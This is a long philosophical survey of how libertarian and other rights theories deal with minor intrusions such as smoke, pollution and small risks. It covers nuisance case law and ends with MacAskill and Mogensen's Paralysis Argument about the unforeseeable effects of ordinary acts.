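Nozick's main reply, as Sobel reads him, was that a person may cross someone's boundary without his consent if she compensates him enough that he is, in his own view, no worse off than if she had done neither. Lawyers would call this protecting the boundary with a liability rule, since a property rule would require his consent. If Ada's smoke bothers Ben about as much as losing a fish from his catch would, she may light the fire and give him a fish.

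Nozick applied the same thinking to airports. He argued that a noisier kind of flight should go on only if passengers gain more from it than the people living nearby lose, and that those who gain should actually pay the neighbours.

One advantage of this reply is that the size of the harm matters, since small intrusions require little compensation and serious ones require a lot. The reply also explains why one may push an unwilling stranger out of the way of a bus without owing him anything, provided he will be glad of it. It does not sacrifice anyone for the general good either, since everyone ends up at least as well off by their own standards.

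Nozick didn't want people to be free to do anything to others as long as they compensated them. He worried that everyone would live in fear if anyone could break their arm and compensate them afterwards. Sobel thinks that a libertarian can't rely much on this fear, because people may also reasonably fear that nobody will help them if they fall down a well, and libertarians don't conclude that they have a right to be rescued.

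Sobel's own objections start from Nozick's view that the core of owning something is the right to decide what happens to it. If Ada may blow smoke over Ben as long as she pays him, she decides what happens to his body. Nozick had complained that redistributive taxation gives people partial ownership of one another, and Sobel points out that Nozick's own reply is open to the same complaint. Ada might even go ahead after Ben has told her that no payment would be enough, because she correctly predicts that he won't mind in the end. She would then be overruling him about his own body, which is the kind of paternalism that libertarians oppose.

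The reply also rules out much of the pollution it was meant to permit. Sobel imagines someone like the American tycoon Howard Hughes, who is rich, terrified of contamination, and will accept no payment, or only an absurdly large one, for a trace of exhaust in his air. He could stop everyone from driving. An official could instead base the payment on how much the exhaust really hurts him, but then the official would be deciding what is good for him.

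Sometimes payment is impossible. Before modern transport, people who lit fires often couldn't reach everyone their smoke affected, and Sobel mentions people on separate islands who can't get to each other. If Ada's smoke drifts to an island and she has no boat, she can't deliver the fish. Risk makes payment harder still. Each of a billion people might accept a small payment for a one-in-a-billion chance of death, but if Ada has to pay for the damage that actually occurs, no sum will satisfy the person who dies. Nozick suggested that people might, while alive, sell their rights to compensation after death. That would give the victim something, but it wouldn't persuade Hughes.

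Philosophers also disagree about whether people who infringe a claim must always compensate the claim's holder. In a case adapted from Feinberg, a hiker in a blizzard survives by breaking the window of an empty cabin and sheltering inside. Many rights theorists think she acted rightly but owes the owner for the window. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, argues against a general duty to compensate, partly because it would be unfair to people who infringe a claim blamelessly, such as someone who acts on an email of permission that a computer glitch sent from the owner's account. This unfairness argument applies less to a polluter, who usually knows whose air she is using.

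Compensation doesn't fit Ada's outlook well. She wanted to leave Ben alone, and although giving him a fish makes up for the smoke, the smoke is still an intrusion.

### Pricing infringements by the harm they do

Sobel instead gives up the assumption that all infringements are equal. Any harm to what a person owns still infringes a right, but a smaller harm, or a smaller chance of one, takes less social good to justify. He suggests that an infringement doing *N* units of harm might be permissible only if it produces at least 20*N* units of good. The multiplier of 20 is only an illustration, and he uses 25 in a later paper.

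Suppose a workshop does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours. If one may add up harms to different people, the total is 1,000 units, and the workshop needs to produce 20,000 units of good. It produces exactly that much if 10,000 customers gain two units each.

If every infringement required the same amount of good to justify it, the workshop could not be justified. Suppose taking a kidney does 1,000 units of harm, so justifying it requires 20,000 units of good. Each neighbour's itch would then require 20,000 units too, and with 1,000 neighbours the workshop would need to produce 20 million.

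Small risks become easy to justify in the same way. A one-in-a-million chance of a 100,000-unit harm has an expected harm of a tenth of a unit, so two units of good are enough to justify imposing it on one person. Flights over Ben's hut could easily produce that much good, but Russian roulette for fun probably couldn't. The owner of a pin still has a claim to it. Someone may borrow a stranger's tennis racket to fend off a deadly attacker, but not just to try it out.

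The ratio conflicts with common intuitions in other cases. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people think diverting it is permissible, but the ratio forbids it, because five lives saved for one lost is well short of twenty to one. And if losing a kidney is less than a twentieth as bad as dying, then under the ratio a surgeon may take Ben's kidney to save a single patient. Sobel concedes that there may be no single multiplier that fits both cases. He suggests that one could use a higher multiplier for harms people intend than for harms they only foresee, or accept that any theory will conflict with some intuitions.

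Someone also has to measure the harm. An official who uses an objective standard may rank the intrusion the owner would prefer as the worse one, which hardly treats him as the owner. If the measure is how much the owner minds, a person who cares little about freedom of conscience gets little protection for it. Sobel doubts that any way of measuring harm will allow flights and mild pollution while forbidding all the redistribution and paternalism that libertarians oppose. For example, taking a little money from people who will hardly notice, to help those in desperate need, looks much like a small infringement with a large benefit.

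In *The Point of Self-Ownership*, Sobel (2015) accepts that the proposal abandons the idea that individuals are inviolable. He doesn't think the proposal is correct, but offers it as the best repair he can find for a view he rejects. He is more drawn to theories that judge acts by their consequences.

The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* describes two objections that the political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen raised to this approach in 2019. One is that it would allow people to harm a few others severely if society gained twenty times as much. An injury of 1,000 units to one person would be permissible if it gave 20,000 people one unit each, which rights are supposed to prevent. The article replies that one can confine the approach to trivial infringements. A rule could then let Ada turn on her lamp without letting her break Ben's leg, however many people would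 benefit.

Mulkeen's other objection concerns paternalism. She imagines a government that requires coffee bars to add vitamins to coffee because they greatly benefit people's health. A customer who hates the idea surely has a right to refuse, but the pricing seems to let the government override him. The Mises Institute article agrees about the coffee but denies that the objection applies to the lamp, since people who turn on their lights aren't trying to improve their neighbours.

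That is true, but it shows only that the cases differ. If the vitamins are tasteless and harmless, the infringement looks trivial, so the restricted rule would still allow it. To protect the customer, the rule must also exclude benefits to the person whose rights are infringed, at least when he doesn't want those benefits. Restricting the rule to trivial cases also brings back some of the trouble with cutoffs, because someone has to decide what is trivial, and a thousand trivial intrusions on one person may not be trivial together.

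Ada couldn't use even the restricted form of the pricing, because she doesn't count her own warmth as a good. Mack, Badhwar and Mulkeen instead try to limit responsibility or the rights themselves so that people have room to act.

### Other theories with strong rights

Freiman argues in *Trivial Rights Infringements* that the liberal philosopher John Rawls has the same problem as libertarians. Rawls counted bodily integrity and personal property among the basic liberties, and held that only other basic liberties could justify restricting them. But a driver who pulls out of her driveway puts a few particles of exhaust into her neighbour's lungs, and if she takes a wrong turn, she might spend ten seconds turning around in a stranger's driveway. Neither act obviously serves a basic liberty, yet both are surely permissible.

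Rawls could reply that his principles mainly concern a society's basic institutions, not each thing a person does. Sobel mentions a similar suggestion by Thomas Hill about Kant, whose principles also risk treating trivial and serious wrongs alike. Hill proposes applying the principle of human dignity first to the system of public laws, and to individual choices only where the laws leave them open. The driver could then follow the traffic laws with a clear conscience. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much exhaust to allow, and they could hardly do so without considering how much harm it does.

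Freiman concludes that people should move away from strong rights and towards something like utilitarianism, since trivial infringements are permissible because they are trivial. This conclusion goes further than the examples require. Sobel's view also takes the size of a harm into account, yet it forbids harming one person to produce only five or ten times as much good for others, which a utilitarian would allow.

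### One person's greenhouse gases

Zwolinski has complained that focusing on individual actions misses much of what is wrong with pollution, since one person's share often makes little or no difference. Torpman replies that strict rights apply to each person's greenhouse gases even if those gases harm nobody. The gases spread through the air and touch other people and their property, and on the strict view that contact is enough to cross a boundary.

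A single person's emissions may do harm too. The philosopher John Broome estimates that one year's emissions by a person in a rich country shorten other people's lives by a few days in total. Divided among billions of people, that is a tiny fraction of a second each. A libertarian who refuses to add up harms to different people can't treat this total as though one person had lost several days. But as Torpman says, even a minuscule harm is a harm to the person who suffers it.

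Torpman then argues that people who freely and knowingly do something implicitly consent to others doing the same kind of thing. Everyone breathes and eats, so everyone consents to "subsistence emissions", the emissions people must produce to meet their basic needs. But poor people who produce no more than that have not consented to anyone's holiday flights. Torpman concludes that emissions beyond subsistence infringe their rights.

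Torpman doesn't think that paying people afterwards would make this permissible. Offsetting, which means cutting or absorbing an equal amount of greenhouse gas elsewhere, is more promising but imperfect. A return flight between New York and London emits more than a ton within hours, while an offsetting scheme will probably take much longer to make up for it and won't benefit exactly the same people the flight affects. Still, he allows that complete offsetting could justify the flight, partly because it may remove people's reason for withholding consent. Since most people don't offset, he judges that their emissions beyond what they need for subsistence violate rights.

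The appeal to consent is the weakest part of this argument. Nobody agrees to anything by breathing, because nobody can choose not to. Torpman can reply that people do no wrong in what they can't avoid, but then that principle, rather than consent, makes subsistence emissions permissible. His account also makes each person's freedom depend, oddly, on what others do. If everyone took holiday flights, everyone would have consented to them, but if one person cut her net emissions to zero, everyone else who could do the same would have to. And if Ben eats his fish raw and sleeps under furs, Ada can't say he has consented to her fires. She may light one if she needs it to survive the winter, but not just to sit beside it on a mild evening.

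## Rights drawn to leave room for action

If Ada's smoke infringes a claim of Ben's, Sobel's twenty-to-one ratio and Nozick's compensation are two proposed ways to make up for it. Another reply is that Ben never had such a claim. If nobody could respect a right and still get through an ordinary day, philosophers have described the right wrongly, and Ada needs no excuse for her fire.

### Mack's elbow room

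The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack developed this reply in a 2015 essay, "Elbow Room for Rights". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have rights so that they can live their own lives in the ways they choose.
2. Claims to keep other people out serve this purpose by protecting each person's liberty to act.
3. If every unwelcome sound, smell or whiff of smoke infringed a claim, people who respected each other's claims could do almost nothing.
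4. Claims that strict would defeat the purpose of having rights.
5. So a sensible account of rights does not count minor intrusions as infringements when people have to make them in order to exercise their own rights.

According to Badhwar, Mack even holds that such things hardly count as intrusions. This lets him keep strong rights. On his account, a minor intrusion infringes no right and needs no justification, but Ben's right against a surgeon who wants his kidney is still as strong as Nozick would want.

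The words "have to" in the last step need interpretation, because Mack means to permit grilling sausages in the garden, which nobody has to do. He must mean that people would lose their room to live if a rule forbade that whole kind of activity. Whether they would depends on how broadly we define the kind. A ban on all fires would cripple life on the island, but a ban on fires lit for pleasure on mild evenings would not.

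Brennan and van der Vossen (2017), in *The Myths of the Self-Ownership Thesis*, argue that ownership in general already works as Mack describes. No system of property treats it as a violation when a passing car flings a small stone against the tyre of a parked one, yet nobody concludes that the owner doesn't own the parked car or that strangers may take it for a drive. Brennan and van der Vossen describe self-ownership as a mixture of claims to exclude others and freedom to use one's own person. Since a liberty is the absence of a duty, expanding the claims reduces the freedom, and vice versa. Unlimited claims would leave no freedom, but with no claims at all, people could punch each other in the face. The two authors think what matters is which mixture is morally best.

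Choosing a mixture requires a standard, and Mack's is that people should be able to live their lives in their own way. *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership* (Bryan 2020) reports Sobel's worry that this standard is too vague for the purpose. The worry seems right about step 5. The earlier steps show that the strictest reading of rights is wrong, but many looser readings would leave people room to act, and the argument does not show which of them is right.

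Ada has a further difficulty because, having no aims of her own, she can't say that her life needs room, though she can say that Ben's does. If she held him to a strict right against smoke, she would stop him from cooking, so she has a reason to give up her own claims against small intrusions. That makes room for Ben, but she gets room only if he gives up his claims too or if everyone must have the same rights, and mere coexistence doesn't require equal rights.

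### The brickmaker and the bonfire

Mack took his idea of a permissible intrusion from an English case, *Bamford v Turnley* (1862). A landowner burned bricks on his land, and the smoke and smell reached a neighbour's house. The neighbour sued for nuisance, roughly the legal wrong of spoiling someone's use of their land. One of the judges, Baron Bramwell, held that people may do what is "necessary for the common and ordinary use and occupation of land and houses", provided they do it "conveniently", or with reasonable thought for the neighbours. His examples included burning leaves and emptying cesspools. He reasoned that every owner who suffers from such disturbances also causes them, that they are slight on both sides, and that everyone therefore gains from a rule of "give and take, live and let live".

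The brickmaker won at trial, but the neighbour appealed and won. Casebriefs' *Bamford v. Turnley* gives the resulting rule that someone whose activity infringes another person's rights must pay damages, even if the activity is necessary or benefits the public. Nearly every landowner burns leaves now and then, but few burn bricks, so the case offers less room for action than its most famous phrase suggests.

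Bramwell's exception also does not cover malice. If Ada lights a smoky bonfire just to make Ben cough, she wrongs him, even if the smoke is no thicker than when she burns her leaves. According to Badhwar, Mack explains this by saying that a malicious intrusion expresses disregard for the other person or his property. Mack's own argument suggests a simpler explanation. Ada can live her life perfectly well without the freedom to annoy Ben on purpose, so her need for elbow room does not justify that freedom.

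This makes Ben's claim rather odd, since the smoke crosses the same boundary either way and he may be unable to tell which kind it is. It is less odd if neighbours owe each other a certain consideration as well as clean air, but then rights no longer seem much like boundaries. The rule also leaves it unclear whether Ada has wronged Ben if she has leaves to burn anyway and is also pleased that he will hate it.

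### Rights that nobody could exercise

Badhwar, like Mack, holds that claims exist to protect people's liberty. She adds an argument from the definition of full self-ownership as the strongest rights that everyone can have at once. People cannot live without sending sound, light and air towards strangers. If these count as violations, Ada's liberty to walk to the spring conflicts with Ben's claim against the sound of her feet, and his liberty to walk conflicts with her claim against the sound of his. Nobody would then have any liberty of action around other people. Badhwar holds that a right one may never exercise is "no right at all", so strict self-ownership fails to meet its own definition. The most extensive rights that everyone can share must allow for minor, unintended and unavoidable intrusions.

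The conflict arises only because Badhwar counts freedom to act as part of owning oneself. A defender of strict rights could say that self-ownership consists only of claims to exclude others, and accept that nobody may move. Almost no libertarian would say this, because a woman who may not lift her own arm hardly owns it in any sense worth having. But Ada's position is close to it. She accepts a rule against interfering but no right to act, so her view can forbid her to walk to the spring without contradicting itself.

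Badhwar also argues that nobody violates a right unless they intend to, could foresee doing so, or are negligent. She is answering Railton, who imagined a gardener spraying his lettuce with an insecticide that drifts next door and gives the neighbour a nervous disorder. Railton held that on a Lockean view the gardener has wrongfully crossed a boundary even if he could not have foreseen the result. Badhwar finds it hard to see how the gardener could have a duty to avoid something he doesn't know he is doing. She writes that there is no such thing as unintended theft, and that if the wind blows her into someone's house, she is not guilty of a home invasion. Sobel points out that people may defend themselves against harm that the person causing it doesn't foresee. Badhwar agrees, but replies that people may also defend themselves against tornadoes, which violate nobody's rights. She adds that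 when the law makes a blameless person pay for damage, it holds only that this person played the crucial part in causing it.

These examples show that the gardener is not to blame, but they show less clearly that he infringed no claim. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake is not a thief, but its owner still has a claim to get it back. The argument also covers only unforeseen intrusions. Ada knows that smoke drifts, and drivers know about exhaust, so Badhwar has to defend everyday intrusions like these as minor and unavoidable.

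### Intruding without doing wrong

Unlike Mack, Mulkeen thinks people cross each other's boundaries all day long when they breathe out carbon dioxide, spread germs by talking, and pollute the air by cooking or keeping warm. But she does not hold them morally responsible for it. According to the Mises Institute article on her work, she holds that a person is responsible for doing something only if he had a reasonable alternative. People cannot survive without breathing and eating, and it is "beyond the bounds of possibility" to do either without contaminating anything. So in her view they are innocent, even though they foresee the intrusions and may do some harm, and they owe those they affect no compensation, or much less than they otherwise would.

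This differs from Mack's view in practice as well as in theory. If Ada's smoke infringes no one's rights, she has no reason to switch when someone invents a cleaner stove. If the smoke is an intrusion, excused because she can't reasonably avoid it, the new stove may take away her excuse.

Mulkeen's argument is strongest for breathing and weaker for activities less necessary to survival. She extends it to whatever people need for a normal life, including wide freedom of movement. Otherwise everyone would have to do only what keeps them alive, and Ada could not light a lamp to read by. But having no reasonable alternative to giving up a normal life is a much weaker excuse than having no reasonable alternative to giving up breathing.

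The excuse also needs a limit. A dying patient with no other donor has no reasonable alternative to taking Ben's kidney, at least if dying is not one, yet self-ownership is supposed to forbid taking it. The obvious solution is to excuse only activities that everyone can carry on together, which include breathing but not taking a neighbour's kidney. This change brings Mulkeen's view closer to Mack's, because it makes the view depend on how much freedom people can share.

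### Vague boundaries and enforceable duties

A theory of rights may not need to say exactly where minor intrusions end. In *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership*, Flanigan (2020) defends self-ownership against the complaint that it depends on vague ideas such as acceptable risk. Critics say that making these ideas precise yields a theory that is either too permissive, letting people impose deadly risks on bystanders for no reason, or too restrictive, forbidding pollution or even ordinary dealings with others. Flanigan replies that the theory doesn't need a precise version of every idea it uses, since people manage to follow laws even though laws are often indeterminate at the edges. She also argues that giving the wrong answer in some cases would not by itself undermine the reasons for accepting the theory.

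Flanigan suggests that people should refrain from imposing a risk when they are reasonably uncertain whether it is acceptable. She admits that "reasonably uncertain" may also be vague, and that she isn't sure how to stop the regress. Another problem with this rule is that conscientious people are often uncertain. If Ada refrained from lighting a fire whenever she had reasonable doubts about her smoke, she would go without heat most evenings.

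Bryan gives up more of the traditional view. He can't imagine a first principle more plausible than the claim that one may bump into someone against his will to save a million lives. On Sobel's view, this is permissible because of how much good it does. Bryan thinks it is permissible because of a duty that the person who gets bumped has. Someone else's duty is not enough, since a courier who has promised to deliver a parcel on time may not shove bystanders out of the way. But if a thief falls asleep with stolen goods, others may take them back for the owner, because the thief has a duty to return them.

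This deals with the case of Mulkeen's coffee-bar customer, which was a problem for the pricing view. Bryan argues that if benefits justified interference, it would be hard to explain why they justify interfering with a man for other people's sake but not for his own. Duties explain the difference, because the customer has no enforceable duty to look after his health and so may refuse the vitamins, however much good they would do him.

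Under Bryan's approach, the case of Ada's fire depends on whether Ben has a duty to put up with the smoke. A small duty of that kind sounds plausible, like the duty to make an easy rescue. But such duties may have limits. Bryan cites Sarah Stroud's point that someone who lives beside a pond where people keep drowning may not have to spend every waking moment pulling them out. Similarly, Ben might have to put up with one smoky evening but not a thousand.

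### A neighbour with bad lungs

Suppose Ben has a lung disease. Ada's evening fire, which the other islanders barely notice, puts him in bed for two days, and Ada knows it. She would put the fire out, since she doesn't count her own warmth as a good. The case is harder for people who want rights to protect everyone and still leave room for ordinary life.

Mack has to say whether an intrusion must be minor to most people or to the person it reaches. If it only has to be minor to most people, Ben has no claim, and rights meant to let people live their own lives don't help him live his. If it must be minor to the person it reaches, Ben has a claim, but a few very sensitive people could then stop every fire on the island, which would in effect restore the strict right. The purpose of rights doesn't settle this, because Ben needs room to live as much as anyone else.

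Badhwar can side with Ben more easily, because her exception covers only unavoidable, harmless side effects, such as annoyances, and Ada foresees the harm. But suppose the sound of speech made Ben ill. His neighbours could then spare him only by keeping silent for life. Their talking would be practically unavoidable but also harmful, so the exception wouldn't excuse it. Yet forbidding them to speak would take away much of the liberty that Badhwar says claims exist to protect.

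Under Mulkeen's test, whether Ada wrongs Ben depends on what she could do differently. If she could burn drier wood, wait for the wind to change, or move her fire to the far beach, she has a reasonable alternative and wrongs Ben by ignoring it. If it is midwinter and she would freeze without the fire, she does nothing wrong and owes him little or nothing. This is sensible, but Ben has no reasonable alternative to breathing. If he douses the fire, he is just as innocent as she is. They could go on interfering with each other without either doing wrong, and the test wouldn't settle whether the fire should burn.

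On Bryan's approach, Ben surely has no duty to spend two days in bed so that someone else can enjoy a fire. It is much less obvious whether he must do so to keep her from freezing, and answering that requires a fairly complete account of what neighbours owe each other. Flanigan's defence helps least because the case is not borderline, since Ben is clearly ill and the others are not. They disagree about whose body sets the standard, and defining "minor" more precisely would not help until they had settled that.

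### Who decides what is minor

One answer is that the person affected decides what counts as interference. *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression*, a libertarian reply to Zwolinski, holds that physical harm is irrelevant to liberty and that what matters is whether the victim "disvalues the invasion for whatever reason". This standard protects Ben's lungs, but it equally protects the man in the Mises Institute article who dreads other people's photons and forbids them to turn on lamps when he is around.

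English judges have preferred an outside standard. In *Walter v Selfe* (1851), another quarrel over brick smoke, the judge asked whether the inconvenience was more than "mere delicacy or fastidiousness" and interfered materially with ordinary physical comfort, by "plain and sober and simple notions among the English people". He found that it did, and he forbade any burning that harmed or annoyed the people next door. Probe International's *Appendix B* notes that he did not need to decide whether the smoke endangered anyone's health. He also said that the air people are entitled to depends partly on "the climate and habits of England". Under this standard, the claim of the man who dreads photons would fail. Ben's might fail too, since the test is ordinary comfort and the smoke troubles nobody with ordinary lungs.

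If English habits fix how much smoke Ben must put up with, then his right depends on convention. Mulkeen's idea of a normal life has the same weakness. The Mises Institute article says that what counts as normal depends largely on social convention, "from which many libertarians recoil", though it leaves open whether there is a reasonable alternative. They recoil because natural rights are supposed to come before convention, so that people can use them to criticise their society's customs. Ada turned to rights over the body because some customs let people treat each other terribly.

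Changing standards don't always show that rights are conventional. Badhwar allows that new technology, scientific knowledge and living conditions can change what people judge to be a mere annoyance. When doctors discover that a kind of smoke damages the lungs, they learn something that was true all along, so a believer in natural rights can consistently accept that the smoke is more than an annoyance.

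Other changes happen without such a discovery. English property lawyers long accepted Lord Camden's dictum that the eye cannot be guilty of a trespass. Then, in *Fearn v Tate Gallery*, the United Kingdom's Supreme Court unanimously held that looking into someone's property can be a nuisance, and a majority found that it was one in that case. Crawford, in *The Tort of Nuisance*, thinks the decision sets an undesirable precedent.

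The law does not always protect a local habit, either. isurv's *Sturges v Bridgman* describes confectioners who had used a noisy pestle and mortar for more than sixty years when a doctor built a consulting room next to their kitchen. They claimed that long use had given them a right to make the noise. The court disagreed because nobody in the doctor's house could have sued to stop it before the consulting room was built.

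A defender of natural rights can let custom settle part of what counts as a violation. Brennan and van der Vossen note that shining a flashlight on someone's house for two seconds isn't trespass, but shining a floodlight through a bedroom window for an hour at midnight is, and they ask where between the two the light becomes serious enough to count. Rights might settle the extremes and leave custom to pick a point between them, just as people may not run each other over whatever the local custom, but need a custom about which side of the road to drive on. This works when it matters more that everyone follows the same rule than which rule they follow, but it doesn't work for Ben, because where the islanders draw the line determines whether he is well or ill. If custom draws that line, it also determines whether he has the protection that rights were meant to guarantee.

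In *A New Essay on Libertarianism and Pollution* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2014), Zwolinski concluded that Nozick, Rothbard and Mack do not fully explain why minor pollution is permissible, but that they agree surprisingly closely on the goal, Bramwell's "live and let live". He was harsher in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, his essay for the Institute of Economic Affairs, where he called none of the attempts "anything close to successful". He expected any successful solution to push libertarians away from absolute rights and towards the more moderate liberalism of Adam Smith and David Hume.

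The agreement matters because these writers start from different ideas about rights and still want people to put up with roughly the same things. But this shared goal doesn't determine how much smoke is too much. Bramwell's reason for the rule was that neighbours cause each other similar, slight nuisances. Other people's smoke is not slight to Ben, and because his lungs keep him from sitting by a fire of his own, he would be putting up with his neighbours' fires and getting nothing in return.

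## Harms that no one can foresee

Ada can find out that her smoke makes Ben ill and move her fire. She can't do the same for most of the people her actions will affect, because many of them are not yet born and she has no idea who they will be. The Paralysis Argument is about these effects. MacAskill and Mogensen direct it at people who believe in constraints on doing harm, and it applies to acts as ordinary as driving to the shop for milk.

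### How a short drive changes who is born

Suppose Ada stops Ben on the path to ask about the weather, and he gets home a minute late. If he and his wife conceive a child that night, it will almost certainly be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. About 200 million sperm could fertilise the egg each time, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one does. Derek Parfit argued that a person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived at around the time they did. Philosophers call an action identity-affecting if it changes which people ever exist.

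A drive through a city affects many people the way Ada's question affects Ben. The driver slightly speeds up or slows down everyone near her, and some of those people were going to conceive a child that day. Each new child then spends a lifetime getting in other people's way, which changes when those people conceive. Wiblin and Harris (2020) estimate, in their introduction to the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, that after 100 or perhaps 200 years, practically everyone alive would be a different person because of one trip to the cinema.

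It is less clear how many people a driver must delay to change one conception. In a 2019 working paper, MacAskill and Mogensen put the figure at 700,000 days of other people's lives, assuming that each person has one child on average. That looks much too high, because 700,000 days is more than twenty lifetimes, which on the same assumption would include over twenty children. Wiblin and Harris give 7,500 days, based on a life of 30,000 days and two children per person, but those numbers imply one conception for every 15,000 days. In the interview itself, MacAskill says 70,000 days, which he takes to be the length of a life, but that is about 190 years.

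Correcting the figure helps the argument. Using 700,000 days, MacAskill and Mogensen had to admit that many drives to the supermarket probably change no conception that day, so they relied on the risk that a drive might. With the corrected figure of 15,000, a drive that slightly delays tens of thousands of people probably does change a conception that day. MacAskill and Mogensen add that a small change to someone's day is likely to alter later days too. If so, Ada may change who is born just by talking to Ben, provided he has not finished having children.

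Some of the new people will drive badly. MacAskill and Mogensen cite American figures that motorists have three or four accidents over a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred will be involved in a fatal accident. If Ada's drive eventually puts a thousand new motorists on the road, they will be involved in about ten fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened. But the motorists they replace would also have been involved in about ten, and some of the people who would have died in those accidents will live. Both numbers grow over the generations. MacAskill says in the interview that a day's shopping by car causes at least hundreds of thousands of early deaths and prevents as many.

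### Why staying at home seems better

Someone who judges acts only by their consequences can let these deaths and rescues cancel out. But she has a different problem, which James Lenman raised in 2000. If an act's unknown effects are much larger than its known ones, she has no idea whether the act is good or bad overall. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who believe in constraints are in a worse position, because for them the deaths and rescues don't cancel.

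Most believers in constraints hold that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. Shelly Kagan pointed out that this is not enough to explain why the driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may not run over the walker on the road. Doing so would harm the walker, but it would also do good by saving the five. To forbid it, we must add that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the Harm Benefit Asymmetry.

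MacAskill and Mogensen also need to compare doing good with letting good happen. Suppose Ada has the only vial of a drug. She can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people she can't reach. She should obviously hand it over. But if doing good outweighed letting good happen by as much as doing harm outweighs letting harm happen, she should save the one herself. They conclude that doing good is no better than letting it happen, other things being equal.

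A simple sum shows how these claims combine. Suppose Ada's drive gives each of *n* people a chance *p* of suffering one unit of harm and the same chance of gaining one unit of benefit. She can expect to do *np* units of each. If harm that she does counts *k* times as much as benefit, the value of driving is

*np − knp = −np(k − 1)*

With a million people and a chance of 0.001, she can expect to do 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 units of good. Because *k* is 2, the harm counts double, so driving carries a penalty of 1,000 units. If she stays at home, people can expect just as much harm and good, but she only allows it. Harm and good that she allows count equally, so they cancel and staying at home carries no penalty. This assumes that staying still is a way of allowing things to happen, which some philosophers dispute.

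A pint of milk is not worth 1,000 units. If *k* were 20, like Sobel's multiplier, the milk would have to be worth 19,000. The vial matters because the penalty would disappear if good Ada did also counted *k* times as much as good she allowed.

Even saving a life fails the test. If Ada pulls a drowning child out of a pond, she becomes partly responsible for everything the child later does and for all the child's descendants. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the unforeseeable effects of saving a life are especially large, so the known benefit of the rescue can't outweigh them. They conclude that someone who believes in constraints should try to do as little as possible, unless she could isolate herself completely from everyone else.

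MacAskill and Mogensen support the sum with a thought experiment called the Dice of Fortuna. A sealed box holds two enchanted dice with an unknown number of sides. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar. The roll saves a life if the total is below average and kills someone if it is average or above. They expect believers in constraints to refuse the dollar, and they think driving to the shop is closely analogous.

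The dice they describe give another reason to refuse, because shaking the box would, on average, kill more people than it saved. Of the 36 possible rolls of two ordinary dice, 15 total less than seven and save someone, while 21 total seven or more and kill someone. Wiblin and Harris use a fairer version, in which an even number saves someone and an odd number kills someone. Most people would still refuse to play, and Wiblin, who leans towards judging acts by their consequences, says he finds the idea a bit horrifying.

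MacAskill and Mogensen think a duty to do as little as possible is absurd, but not everyone agrees. MacAskill recalls that when one journal rejected their paper, one of its editors simply accepted that people ought to do nothing.

### Whether distant deaths are the driver's doing

The obvious reply is that Ada can't be blamed for what she can't foresee. Lenman held that people should ordinarily not regard an effect as a moral concern at all if even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee it. He thought they should attend to more local matters and try to live "virtuously, with dignity and mutual respect".

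MacAskill and Mogensen respond by asking what makes an effect foreseeable. If only effects that were certain to happen counted, people could take reckless risks with each other's lives. A fixed probability cutoff, like the one Sobel criticised for small risks, would let Ada press a button for a small reward even if its chance of killing a million people was just below the cutoff. The cutoff must therefore be lower for worse outcomes. But then Ada is weighing a harm's probability against its severity, which the Paralysis Argument already requires.

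This is a good reply to anyone who wants a cutoff, but *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh's doctoral thesis (2020), gives a simpler one. Ada can't predict who will die because of her drive, or when, but she can predict that some people will. Unruh compares her to someone who tips an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. That person clearly has a reason not to do it, even without knowing the details. In the interview, MacAskill makes a similar point using the example of a bomb left in a forest, and adds that the harms become foreseeable to anyone who has heard the argument.

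But the chemical and the bomb only do harm, whereas Ada's drive is as likely to prevent any particular person's early death as to cause it. Lenman's reply may appeal to people partly because they sense this difference.

Another reply appeals to other people's choices. If Ada's drive leads to the birth of a man who commits a murder, he, not Ada, is the murderer. Warren Quinn suggested that the stronger reason against doing harm might not cover harms that are remote from our actions and come more directly from someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an arms dealer who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dealer knows that the dictator will use them on civilians and will buy them from a competitor if the dealer refuses. Most people think the dealer should refuse, even though the dictator's choices come between the sale and the deaths.

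The case shows that a person isn't always excused because someone else chose to do the harm. Such choices may still matter, since the dealer knows what his customer intends and Ada knows nothing about the murderer. But the reply could excuse only some of the harm. Many fatal accidents involve no wrongdoing by anyone, and they are enough to give Ada a penalty.

Perhaps the chain of causes is too long and tangled for Ada to count as doing the harm. According to Fiona Woollard, a person does harm only if every link between her behaviour and the harm is a fact of the right kind, usually a fact about something present rather than something absent. A chain that runs through centuries of traffic jams and chance meetings will almost certainly have a link that fails this test. MacAskill and Mogensen reply by imagining a magician's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If someone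 presses the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. Whoever presses the button plainly kills that person, however complicated the mechanisms are.

This is the weakest of their replies. They admit that they don't know whether the mistake lies in Woollard's kind of test or in the assumption that a long chain will probably fail it. The box also differs from Ada's drive in an important way, because her drive isn't connected to anyone's death as reliably as pressing the button is. Pressing the button makes it certain that someone who was safe will die, so we are confident, without looking inside the box, that the person who pressed it killed her.

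Suppose a driver unknowingly delays a bank robber in traffic, so that he arrives three minutes late and the robbery goes a little differently. In one sense the driver caused that particular robbery, since a different one would have happened without her, but few people would say that she harmed the bank's customers. Ada's effect on future accidents is often similar, because accidents would have happened anyway and she only changed which ones. The comparison is imperfect, since the robber's victims are much the same people either way, whereas Ada's drive kills some people who would have lived and spares others. Still, it shows that someone can change how a harm comes about without having done the harm in the sense that matters.

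Chappell's *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports a suggestion by David O'Brien that depends on what Ada intends. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm that someone aims at, or uses as a means, is harder to justify than one she merely foresees as a side effect. Ada doesn't intend anyone's death when she goes out for milk, and the deaths don't help her get it, so she may go if constraints cover only intended harms.

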